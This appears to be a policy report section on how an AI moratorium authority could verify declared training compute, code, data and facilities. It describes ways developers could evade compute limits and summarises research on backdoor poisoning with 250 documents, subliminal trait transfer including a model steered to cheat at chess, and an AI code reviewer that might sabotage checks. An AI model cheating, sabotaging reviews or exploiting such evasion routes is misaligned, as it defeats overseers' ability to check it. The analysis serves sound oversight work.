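The Commission's exception for public synthetic data would be a mistake in a moratorium. It would let a developer generate a trillion tokens, post them online and then train on them without counting the compute used to generate them. The Commission reasons that a company may be unable to tell public AI-written text from other public text, which is fair when somebody else generated the text. But a developer knows which text it generated, so it should count the compute used to generate that text whether or not it has published it.

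A good reason to leave the parent's training compute out of a distilled model's total is that a single parent can have hundreds of students, and its compute would be counted again for each. But leaving it out also lets a student benefit from a large run that doesn't count towards its total. Suppose the finished 70-billion-weight model generates 2 trillion tokens and a new 7-billion-weight model trains on them. Generating the tokens takes 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP and training on them takes 8.4 × 10^22, so the new model stays well below the ban's limit, even though much of its ability comes from a run six times the limit. The developer should have to name every parent model, and any student of an exempted model, whatever the student's size, should need the authority's permission.

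Failed and trial runs should also appear in the declaration, on a separate line. The Commission excludes experiments if they help the model only through what people learn from them. But even a failed experiment can produce usable weights, and a developer could declare a second model as a "trial run". Accidents also add to the compute used. If a hardware failure destroys a day's progress, the example cluster has to repeat about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP of work that is not counted in the 15 trillion tokens.

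The two sets of rules differ most for models that already exist. Suppose a developer gives DeepSeek-V3 another 9 × 10^22 FLOP of training. The Commission's method would raise the model's total from about 3 × 10^24 to 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The MIRI draft counts only the new training, which falls just below the post-training limit. Leaving out the earlier training is sensible for old models, because Scher and colleagues could find confident compute estimates for only some of them. For a model trained under the treaty, the authority would already have the earlier figure, so the developer could easily add it to the total.

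### The American reporting rule of 2024

The United States came close to requiring regular reports on large training runs. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies building the most powerful models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent those companies a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September (Federal Register, 2024).

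Companies would have had to notify the bureau every quarter if they were conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The same duty would have applied to computing clusters with a peak above 10^20 operations a second, about 100,000 H100s in FP16. The bureau would then have sent questions about training plans, security, ownership of the weights and safety test results. Companies would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to fill gaps in a notification or answer, and seven days to answer follow-up questions.

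A company that stopped such work would have had to confirm for seven quarters in a row that it had nothing to report. This requirement would suit a moratorium well, because if a developer just stops reporting, the authority cannot tell whether it has stopped training or started hiding it. A signed statement that there is nothing to report makes somebody responsible if it is false.

The rule gave less guidance on how to count operations. It covered whole-number as well as floating-point arithmetic, so companies could not have avoided it by switching number types. It also counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. Engineers sometimes count the pair as one, which would halve the total for the example run. But the rule gave no formula or margin of error and did not address synthetic data or distillation. These gaps may have mattered little at the time, since the bureau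 expected at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. The example run is about a sixteenth of the size that would have required a notification.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), lost its legal basis when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. A later order, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, required agencies to look for actions under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy, and to suspend, revise or rescind them as appropriate. In February 2026 an unofficial tracker still listed the rule as proposed, with no final version.

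Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that Biden's order at least showed that governments can administer reporting based on compute. That seems right, but the companies had little reason to lie about a figure that would not have stopped them from training, and under a moratorium they would have a reason to lie. Ansari also notes that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on the companies' own figures, and that none has an independent technical way to check them.

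### Setting the tolerance

The European Commission accepts an estimate that is, in the company's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. The company must also record its method, assumptions and uncertainties. For a declared 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be between 4.4 and 8.2 × 10^24. This margin is reasonable for the Commission's purpose, because companies often have to make the estimate before training ends and it mainly determines which legal duties they have. If a company estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the true figure is just over 10^25, the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, it will take on some of those duties late. For the example run, however, 30% is 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, almost twice the ban's limit.

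It is better to base the tolerance on the smallest hidden run that would matter. To rule out a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP, the authority would have to know the example run's total to within 16%. The margin would shrink to 1.6% for a hidden run of 10^23 FLOP and 0.16% for one of 10^22. The treaty should state the tolerance in FLOP, not as a percentage, because 1% of a 10^26 FLOP run is 10^24 FLOP, which is as much as the ban allows for an entire run.

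A tolerance of 10^23 FLOP looks achievable for the model-based estimate. Training software records every batch, so the developer knows almost exactly how many tokens it has used, and fixed counting rules would remove most other differences. The authority's own hardware measurements may be much less accurate, but widening the tolerance to match them would let the developer legally use the extra compute. It is better to keep the developer's duty strict and make up for weak measurements with other checks.

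A developer cannot predict how often its hardware will fail, so it might reasonably miss its planned end date or utilization by 10%. But it should not exceed the approved FLOP total unless the authority grants an extension first.

A total that is too low can also be suspicious. If the example run used all its chips for 45 days but did 10% less work than planned, a shortfall of 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP, then either utilization was only 36% or the chips spent part of the time on something else. Developers would also be tempted to request more compute than they need, to have some to spare. The authority could discourage this by comparing each developer's forecasts with the compute it actually used over several runs, because honest forecasts should be too low about as often as they are too high.

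### Splitting a run into pieces

An accurate compute count is not enough if the developer can decide where one run ends and the next begins. The limits in Article IV apply to each run, and neither version has a rule for adding runs together. A developer without an exemption could stop the example run just short of 10^22 FLOP, save a checkpoint and call the rest a new run. It would need about 630 pieces, each lasting about 1.7 hours, and on a literal reading it would not have to report any of them. The authority could object that the pieces form a single "computational process" under the draft's definition, and it would have a good case. It could also notice the activity, because the chips would be at a monitored site. Still, the treaty should state whether such pieces count as one run.

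The run's 4,096 chips could also be spread over 256 rooms of 16 H100s each, the largest group that the draft allows outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues anticipated this by defining chips that work together over a network as one cluster, wherever they are, but someone still has to find out that they are working together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several data centres with around 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run. If they belong to different cloud companies in different countries, each company and each national regulator may see only a harmless part. A speaker quoted in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* argued that international reporting would help to detect such runs.

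A developer could also train seven models separately, with 9 × 10^23 FLOP each, and then average their weights into one. The result would probably be worse than a single model trained on all the data, but none of the seven runs would exceed the ban's limit. Under the Commission's method, the developer would have to add up the compute from all seven.

The same principle would deal with most kinds of splitting. Each set of weights would have a running total of the compute that went into it. Any further training would add to that total, even if a different company did it a year later in another country, so a developer would gain nothing by dividing a run into 630 pieces.

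The authority would also need a separate compute total for the site. Suppose that the developer copies the checkpoint from day 30 of the example run and trains two versions for 15 days each on the same cluster, one after the other. Each model ends up with a total of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The two totals add up to 12.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but the chips have done only 8.4 × 10^24, because both totals include the first 30 days. An inspector could not match the model totals alone to the hardware, and might not realise from the site total alone that there were two models.

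*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes compute accounting, which is based on the site total. The data centre logs what its chips do, inspectors check the log, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. The original 45-day run would take about 4.4 million chip-hours. At 40% utilization, 70,000 unexplained chip-hours, or 1.6% of that, would be enough to reach the draft's post-training limit.

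## Declaring the architecture and training methods

Two developers can each use 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP and produce models of very different ability because one has better methods. A declaration could therefore also describe the model's architecture and training methods. The architecture is how many layers of calculation the model has, how wide they are and how they connect. Training methods include the rule for adjusting the weights, the reinforcement learning procedure and the way the software divides work among thousands of chips. The training code contains nearly all of this, and developers are especially reluctant to show it to anyone.

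### What developers would have to disclose

A rule that only limits compute needs almost no information about methods. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a company whose model reaches 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission within two weeks and show that the model meets the threshold, for which a compute estimate is enough.

The Act requires more in Annex XI, which lists the technical documentation that most providers of general-purpose models must keep and give to the Commission's AI Office on request. This documentation covers the architecture, the number of parameters (weights), the training methods, and the main design choices with the reasons for them. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, turns the list into a standard form. A developer can complete the form with general descriptions and no code, but the Act lets the Commission request access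 to source code when it evaluates a model.

Both versions of the MIRI draft go further and require all the training code. The 2025 text also bars any run above 10^22 FLOP from using a technique that is not on its approved list, the AI Technique Whitelist. The carve-out clause does not lift this rule, so it would apply to exempted runs too. The draft defines AI methods broadly to include architectures, ways of preparing data, ways of splitting work among chips, and reinforcement learning algorithms, but not methods that leave the weights unchanged, such as better prompts.

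The website version has no list of approved methods. *Article VIII* of *If Anyone Builds It* restricts research that would make frontier models more capable or more efficient, so a reviewer would have to work out from the code whether a method is forbidden.

### How better methods change the value of a FLOP

A fixed compute limit becomes looser as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a 10^24 FLOP run two years from now will achieve what takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP today. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.8× a year, close to the 3× that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 from models released between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2× to 6× a year, also from a 2024 study.

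Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models on a common scale of ability, estimated 6×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used the models that had reached each level of ability with record-low compute, and drew a line through them for each level. These lines had a weighted average of 60× and a median of 16×, and the post forecast about 20× for the following year. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviewed the evidence and settled on 10×, including post-training.

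*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested individual innovations in small experiments and extrapolated to larger runs. According to Epoch AI, the results imply algorithmic progress of only 2.2× a year for runs of around 10^23 FLOP.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range given | Value of a 10^24 FLOP run after two years, in today's FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2× | – | 5 × 10^24 |
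| Halving every eight months | 2.8× | – | 8 × 10^24 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 2–50× | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2–50× | 10^26 |
| MIRI | 20× | 2–200× | 4 × 10^26 |

The ranges are so wide partly because few developers publish their compute, and a line through two or three models can give absurd results. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute, which would imply a 240-million-fold improvement per year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) still found that published estimates differed by an order of magnitude.

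Epoch AI's figure of 10× seems reasonable for planning, provided that the authority also prepares for 2× and 50×. At 10×, a run just below the MIRI draft's reporting threshold would in two years produce a model as capable as one trained at the ban's limit today.

All these rates come from a period of open competition, and a moratorium would probably slow progress. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, two changes account for 88% of the extrapolated gains between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The other was a better balance between the numbers of weights and training tokens. Both changes help more in larger runs, so some of the measured progress came from growing compute, which a moratorium would cap. The evidence for this is thin, because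 the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the conclusions are about runs 100,000 times larger.

A ban on research would slow progress further. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guesses that a ban would cut effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. But Scher also expects AI systems, which are harder to find than human researchers, to do much of the remaining work.

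An average rate also hides sudden jumps. The transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. The gain from a method also depends on the size of the run. In the experiments described above, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10^16. Limiting runs by "effective compute", the FLOP total times the gain from better methods, would require a multiplier for each method, and nobody could set a reliable one for a new method before trying it at full size. The authority could much more easily check whether a run uses any method that was not already known, but it would need to see the code or have some substitute for it.

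### What the authority could learn from the code

The best reason to inspect an exempted run's code is to catch secret research done elsewhere. Scher reports that researchers developed about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with computing equivalent to fewer than eight H100s, and knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But a new method is much more valuable in a large run, and the largest clusters would be at monitored sites, so an exempted run would be an ideal opportunity to use one. If inspectors found an unpublished method in the code for a medical model, they would have reason to ask where it came from, even if the run itself was harmless.

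Knowing the methods would also help the authority set limits. Under the 2025 text, the Director-General can change the FLOP thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Director-General would find it hard to use that power sensibly without knowing what the latest methods can do. The authority also needs the code to re-run part of the training as a check.

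A description of the architecture is enough to check the compute estimate. By a rule of thumb from the paper by Kaplan and colleagues, a standard transformer has about 12 × layers × width² weights. With 80 layers and a width of 8,192, that makes 64 billion, and variations in layer design and the vocabulary tables could account for the rest of the example run's 70 billion. An inspector can confirm these dimensions from any checkpoint, which contains every block of weights. But the finished weights do not record which rule the developer used to adjust them or how the reinforcement learning worked.

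It is hard to tell a model's purpose from its code or architecture. A driving model usually has distinctive inputs and outputs, such as camera images and steering commands. But a medical language model and a general assistant, which can look alike from outside the data center, could also share exactly the same code and differ only in their training data. Data may also explain most of the recent gains in efficiency. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely reason. A review of methods could miss that improvement completely.

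### Trade secrets and rival inspectors

Scher acknowledges that secret methods are often small pieces of knowledge and therefore hard to protect. One example is the better balance between weights and tokens, which was one of the two most important advances in the study of algorithmic progress. Its practical lesson was to use roughly 20 tokens for every weight, which an inspector could easily learn and remember.

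Under the 2025 text, American and Chinese inspectors must approve each run. They could not take away storage devices or data, but they could go home remembering each other's methods. The treaty is meant to slow the spread of powerful methods, but it would then help spread them. This is especially awkward for MIRI because Scher also recommends keeping existing methods and data secret so that covert projects cannot use them.

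Requiring exempted runs to use published methods would remove much of the problem. Both countries would already know the techniques, so inspectors would see engineering details and settings but few new ideas. Scher suggests that open-source developers may be several months behind the frontier. If the gap were six months, a developer using published methods would need about 1.7 times as much compute if algorithmic efficiency improved 2.8× per year, or 3.2 times as much if it improved 10×. That increase is acceptable for a medical project with permission to exceed the ban's limit.

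The MIRI draft does not specify whether the approved list would be public or limited to published techniques. If the list could include secret techniques, a company would have to reveal a technique to get it approved, and the draft does not specify who would see the application. It would be fairer to let the company choose between keeping a technique secret and using it in an exempted run.

### Problems with an approved list

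An approved list of methods makes reviews simpler, because inspectors can refuse an unfamiliar method without judging whether it is dangerous. The same rule would block new safety methods until they were approved. For example, a technique for making models more honest would need approval because it changes the weights.

The authority also could not easily approve safety methods and refuse the rest. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, began partly as safety research and also made chatbots much more useful. A list of approved methods written before its invention would have excluded it. Runs below the reporting threshold would not always have shown its value. Epoch AI thinks the method would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, although it became important for GPT-4.

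Scher and colleagues want research restrictions to be as narrow as possible, and the authority can amend the list. But Article IV sets no deadline for deciding on a new technique, and its carve-out clause mentions safety evaluations but not safety training. The authority could instead approve a technique provisionally for one run of a stated size, then use the results to decide by a fixed date whether to add the technique to the list.

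The authority would also have to decide how specific the list should be. Developers could hide almost any new algorithm under an entry as broad as "reinforcement learning", but if entries fixed every setting, an engineer would have to apply for permission to change the learning rate after a sudden jump in error.

Forms like the EU's have a similar problem, because their categories go out of date. A single parameter count no longer describes the many models that use only some of their weights at a time. Reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem before answering, improved results on some maths and science tests by about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. A form with questions mainly about pre-training would have missed it. The authority should be able to revise its categories at least once a year, and each form should include a question about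 any important method that the other questions do not cover.

### Reading the code on site

As a compromise, the 2025 text already lets inspectors read the code at the data centre without taking a copy. A competent inspector with enough time could learn almost everything about the declared methods. But training code can be very long, and without excerpts to take away, an inspector will find it hard to get a second opinion or compare the code with another developer's. On-site reading also does not stop inspectors from remembering what they read, and it does not prove that the chips will run that code.

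An AI reviewer could check for violations while revealing little to the authority about how the developer's methods work. Scher proposes a system that reads the code and experiment logs and reports only findings relevant to compliance, such as that a file contains a new training algorithm. The authority would have to trust this system, however. Scher warns that developers might trick it, that it might sabotage the process or not be good enough, and that inspectors would need proof that it had reviewed the right code every time. Baker and colleagues list related unsolved problems, including how to detect code written to deceive a check. For now, AI review could help inspectors decide what to read but could not replace them.

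### Hash commitments and escrow

A hash commitment would let the developer keep its code private unless a dispute arose. Before the run, the developer uses a program to turn each file into a short string of characters, called a hash, and submits the hashes to the authority. Changing one comma in a file produces a different hash, and a good hash function makes it impractical to construct another file that matches. The developer should add some random text to each file first, so that nobody can identify a public program by hashing it and comparing the results. If a dispute arises, the developer hands over the file and the authority checks that its hash matches.

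Until then, the authority learns only that the developer had settled on some set of files by a certain date. It does not know whether the files contain forbidden methods, or even whether they are training code, so it might never find grounds for a dispute. Random checks would help a little, but if the developer put a forbidden method in one of 200 files and the authority opened ten at random, it would have only a 5% chance of finding the method.

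Hashes are better at preventing a developer from altering its records after the fact. Suppose that inspectors find an unexpected ability on day 30 and ask for the reinforcement learning code. The developer could spend a night preparing a harmless version, unless it had already lodged a hash of the code, in which case it would have to produce the original or explain why it could not. To keep this protection, the developer would have to lodge a new hash before every change to the code. Scher mentions a similar option, a cryptographically signed ledger of a company's code for later audits.

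A developer could still claim to have lost the original file. Escrow prevents this because a third party holds a copy and releases it only under agreed conditions. Businesses already use escrow for ordinary software, so that a customer can get the source code if the supplier goes bankrupt. Under a moratorium, the authority would learn no more at first than it would from a hash, but it could count on getting the file later. The authority still would not know whether the deposit was complete, so an inspector should watch someone build the program from the deposited files and run it briefly.

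An escrow agent holding every exempted developer's code would be an obvious target for spies. It would be safer to keep each encrypted copy in a sealed cabinet at the developer's data centre and divide the key among the authority, the developer's state and a rival state. Any two of them could open the copy, because if all three had to agree, a state that had helped its developer to cheat could block the investigation.

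### Declaring attributes instead of code

A developer could also declare a list of facts about the run, as under Annex XI, without handing over code. The compute declaration already contains some of these facts, such as the number of weights and the passage length. For the example run, the list would add the number of layers, the width and the types of reinforcement learning. Rival inspectors would learn much less from this than from the code. The authority could check the compute formula, compare the run with earlier ones and confirm the architecture from a checkpoint.

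A check of the declaration could not confirm most of the training methods, and it would not discover a method that the developer left out. The form could require the developer to state explicitly that the run uses no unpublished or unapproved technique. Scher suggests that at least five employees from different divisions could sign a similar statement about restricted research. This takes little effort and gives several people a reason to object, but Scher concedes that it would not stop a highly competent adversary.

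For the example run, a combination of these compromises seems better than any one alone. Sixty days before the start, the developer would declare the attributes, match each technique to an entry on the list, lodge hashes of all the code and place the sealed copy in the data centre. Inspectors would read on site any code that did not come unchanged from public libraries. If the run used published methods, that code might be a small part of the total, but a dishonest developer would have to hide anything new there. The authority would then have good evidence of what the developer said it would run, but it would still have to repeat parts of the training to find out whether the chips actually ran it.

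## Declaring the training data

A medical model and a general assistant can share the same code, so until testing begins, the training data is the best evidence of what an exempted run is for. The data also largely determines which dangerous subjects the model learns about. Existing laws and proposals differ widely on how much of the data a developer has to show. The EU's AI Act requires only a short public summary, whereas the MIRI draft would give the authority's staff access to all the data.

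### The EU's public summary

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. The summary covers all stages of training, but the level of detail depends on the source of the data.

| Source | What the provider publishes |
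|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or images; a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and its type |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are already public knowledge; otherwise a general description |
| Web pages the provider collected | Crawler names, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
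| User data | Whether the provider used any, and from which products |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it |
| Anything else, such as scanned books | A description in prose |

The provider also chooses one of three size bands for each type of content. The top band for text starts at 10 trillion tokens, so the example run would be in the same band as a run ten times larger. The form does not require the exact mix of sources, so readers could not tell whether medical text made up 60% of the data or 0.6%. If 10 trillion of the example run's tokens came from public datasets, the provider would not have to name any dataset smaller than 300 billion tokens.

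These gaps make sense because the summary is meant to help people with legitimate interests, "including copyright holders", enforce their rights, according to the Act's recital 107. A novelist needs to know whether the developer copied a site full of pirated books, but not how much virology the training data contains. The Commission also hopes that researchers will use the summaries to study risks. However, the section on removing unwanted content covers only illegal material, and most text that could help someone make a weapon is legal.

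An exemption authority would need several things that the form leaves out:

- how much hazardous biology, chemistry and cyber material the developer found, how it filtered this material and what it kept
- the reinforcement learning tasks, and the programs or models that score the answers
- the instructions given to any model that generated synthetic data, and the weights that model started from
- any personal or classified records in the data, and who may look at them

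Providers have been slow to publish even the short form. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. The Commission's AI Office could not yet penalise anyone. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August, and three weeks later it sent providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The AI Office can check that a provider has completed the form correctly, but it does not check whether the provider used a specific work.

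### Supervised access to all the data

Under the 2025 text of the MIRI draft, the developer's state must include all training data in its report and let the authority's staff examine the data under supervision, with a log of what they view and protections against copying. They can do this at the data centre or through another secure channel that the authority approves. Scher and colleagues intend these restrictions to protect health records, classified data, trade secrets and banking data. If the staff do not get enough access, the authority can refuse the run.

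The sensible reading of the reporting duty is that the data stays on site and the report identifies the files, since a report that included all the data would itself be a copy. The developer could lodge a hash of each file, so that the authority can confirm it is using the same data if it later re-runs parts of the training.

Even with access to all the data, inspectors could not read all of it. At 300 words a minute, one person would need about 70,000 years to read 15 trillion tokens. Inspectors would have to rely on samples and search software, but the draft does not specify what software they could bring. A developer that can read the log will also learn what the inspectors suspect, so it would be better to seal the log and open it only if something leaks.

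Hospital patients are unlikely to have agreed to let American and Chinese officials read their files. Inspectors could instead run an agreed program on site that reports only totals, and read individual files only after the hospital has removed names and other identifying details. Classified records are harder to inspect, since a state will not want to show them to a rival, and refusing access would be grounds for denying the run. The simplest rule is to ban classified records from exempted runs, and a medical model should rarely need them.

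### Filtering hazardous text

There is good evidence that filtering training data can change what a model knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, with and without text related to biological threats. They made a list of suspicious terms and flagged every document that contained at least two. The stricter filter removed all flagged documents, or 8.42% of all documents in the main stage of pre-training. For the last 50 billion tokens, they also tried having a small classifier review the flagged documents, which cut the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96%.

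The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on questions about biological threats when they had no list of answers to compare. They also substantially resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas fine-tuning had typically undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. The filter used less than 1% of the training compute, so developers would have little reason to object to the added compute.

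Filtering did not stop the models from using hazardous information in the prompt, and none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood such prompts combined with fine-tuning. The results are also less reassuring for a medical model than for a general one. When they checked whether filtering had damaged harmless biology knowledge, they left out virology and medical genomics because these overlapped too much with the hazardous topics. A medical model may need both, so its developer would have good reason to want a looser filter, and the authority would have to examine the borderline documents to decide whether to allow it.

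Several frontier developers had said that they filtered their pre-training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, by what method, or how they tested the result. The declaration should include all four. The percentage removed is not enough on its own, because a crude filter can discard many harmless documents and still miss dangerous ones.

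Even a filter with a high success rate can leave many hazardous documents in the data. Suppose the example run starts with 15 billion documents, of which 0.1% are hazardous. A filter that catches 99% of the hazardous ones would still leave 150,000, about six times as many as in the collection that O'Brien and colleagues used for their fine-tuning attacks. Those attacks largely failed, so the remaining documents might do little harm, but the authority should know roughly how many there are.

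### How 250 documents can change a model

Much smaller amounts of data can matter if someone designs them to. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many documents it takes to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the data. Each poisoned document had ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

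At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were not. The largest models needed no more than the smallest, although they trained on over 20 times as much clean data. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens.

In the example run, the same documents would make up about 0.000003% of the tokens. If inspectors picked a million of its 15 billion documents at random, they would have less than a 2% chance of finding any of the 250. If they did find one, they might not recognise it, since a more careful attacker would avoid obvious gibberish.

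The example model is over five times the size of the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch, so the number might not apply to it. They also did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic safety training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. But when they fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

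A developer can declare where each file in its training data came from, how it screened the files, and that it did not knowingly add a backdoor. It cannot honestly promise that the data contains no backdoors, because strangers can put poisoned pages on the web. A false statement in the declaration would be a violation, but failing to notice 250 poisoned pages posted by a stranger should not be.

### Data from other models

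Inspectors could read every word of some synthetic data and still miss a trait that a model would learn from it. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's output that is unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell the teacher that it loves cats, for example, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest. The student sometimes develops a preference for cats too.

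This seems to work only if the teacher and student began as the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried to pass on preferences for cats, dogs and tigers from an OLMo model to a Qwen model, but the student named each animal no more often than before.

Newer experiments have tested traits other than favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a chess game that a model can win only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. They steered a teacher towards cheating and trained students on 100,000 of its number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In another experiment, a teacher learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained only on that teacher's numbers answered in French to 23.5%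 of prompts with female names and to none with male names.

A judge model can pass on traits without writing any of the training data. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small student models write made-up words or numbers, which a judge with a favourite animal scored. The student's preference clearly moved towards the judge's in 17 of 46 valid experiments. The shifts were small; in one, the relative likelihood of two animal names changed by about 7%. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family.

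Nief and colleagues doubt that subliminal learning reliably passes on traits. In their experiments, it appeared with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when its standing instructions were the same as in training, but in only 12.9% when they removed the instructions, against a baseline of 8.9%. The students in *Beyond Owls* were also trained with LoRA, so those results do not show that the effect occurs when all the weights are trained.

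For the example run, this makes subliminal learning a minor concern in pre-training, which starts from random weights and trains all of them. The risk is greater in post-training, where developers may use LoRA and a teacher or judge made from a checkpoint of the same model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method for identifying and preventing the transfer, which might eventually give inspectors a direct test. Until such tests are reliable, inspectors need to know which models were used in the run.

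The declaration should include each teacher's exact version, the weights it started from, its instructions and any steering, as well as its name. Instructions matter because, in the cat experiment, the teacher's weights were ordinary and its preference came entirely from its instructions. The EU form already requires providers to identify models that generate synthetic data, including feedback for reinforcement learning. But it excludes models that only clean or enrich data, and providers can list a public synthetic dataset without naming the model that generated it.

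### What inspectors need to see in full

Percentages are enough for the broad mix of sources, languages and dates, because small errors would rarely affect the authority's decision. Percentages can also reveal that a declared purpose is misleading, for example if a "medical" model is trained mostly on computer code. For hazardous material, the developer should give absolute numbers and let inspectors examine the filter, along with samples of what it removed and what it flagged but kept.

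Inspectors should have full access to the post-training data, especially the reinforcement learning tasks. Forty thousand tasks of 1,000 tokens each would make up 0.0003% of the example run's data, but a few thousand hacking exercises among them could make a medical model capable of cyberattacks. Ten inspectors could read all 40,000 in about a month of working days, which fits the 30 days the timetable allows for reviewing a complete declaration. They would also need the scoring programs, because a harmless-looking task can reward harmful behaviour.

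### A specimen data declaration

Suppose the example run is meant to produce a model that answers doctors' questions and summarises patient records. Sixty days before the run starts, its developer might declare the figures below, which are invented for this example.

| Item | Declaration | Inspectors' access |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 15 trillion tokens, including repeats | Hashes of all files |
| General web text | 10.5 trillion (70%) | Search and samples |
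| Books and non-medical science | 1.8 trillion (12%) | Search and samples |
| Computer code | 0.9 trillion (6%) | Search and samples |
| Medical literature | 0.6 trillion (4%); each document used four times | Search and samples |
| Hospital records | 0.6 trillion (4%), from 30 million patients; names removed | Totals from an agreed program; individual files on request |
| Synthetic case histories | 0.6 trillion (4%) | Samples and all instructions to the teacher |
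| Teacher | An unmodified open-weight model from another family; exact version and hash attached | A copy to run on site |
| Judge | A copy of this run's day-42 checkpoint, to be fine-tuned on 200,000 doctors' ratings | All ratings and instructions; hash within a day of its creation |
| Hazard filters | Documents removed: biology 3.1%, chemistry 0.8%, cyber 1.4%; test results attached | Filter code; samples of removed and kept documents |
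| Exceptions to the filters | 12,000 virology papers, listed by title | All |
| Post-training | 2 million example answers; 40,000 reinforcement learning tasks | All data and scoring programs |
| Exclusions | No classified records or user data; no other model generated, rewrote, selected or scored the data | Staff interviews and data-processing logs |

The authority should ask about the judge model first. The judge will start from the same weights as the student, which is when subliminal learning is most likely. It also does not exist yet, so the developer can declare only its plan for making the judge, and inspectors should test the model before post-training begins.

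The 12,000 virology papers also need expert review. But the biggest problem is that only 12% of the data is medical, even counting the synthetic case histories. The developer could fairly argue that a model needs a lot of general text to learn language and reasoning. The developer would still be training a general assistant with extra medical knowledge, though, and the authority would have to decide whether that qualifies as medical technology.

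## Declaring the facility and inspecting it on site

The compute, code and data declarations all describe work on particular chips in a particular building. To check these declarations, inspectors need to know which chips those are, what connects them and whether any are missing. The MIRI draft would give the authority much of this information through a national chip register, but an exempted run would need a more detailed declaration of its own site.

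### The chip register

Article V of the draft by Scher and colleagues gives each state 120 days to register every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s. The register must include each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers or other identifiers where available, and the connections between them. The state must update the register at least every 90 days. It must also give the authority 14 days' notice before moving any chips and wait for approval, and inspectors may watch the move. Broken chips count as working ones until the authority certifies their destruction, so a state cannot write off working chips as scrap.

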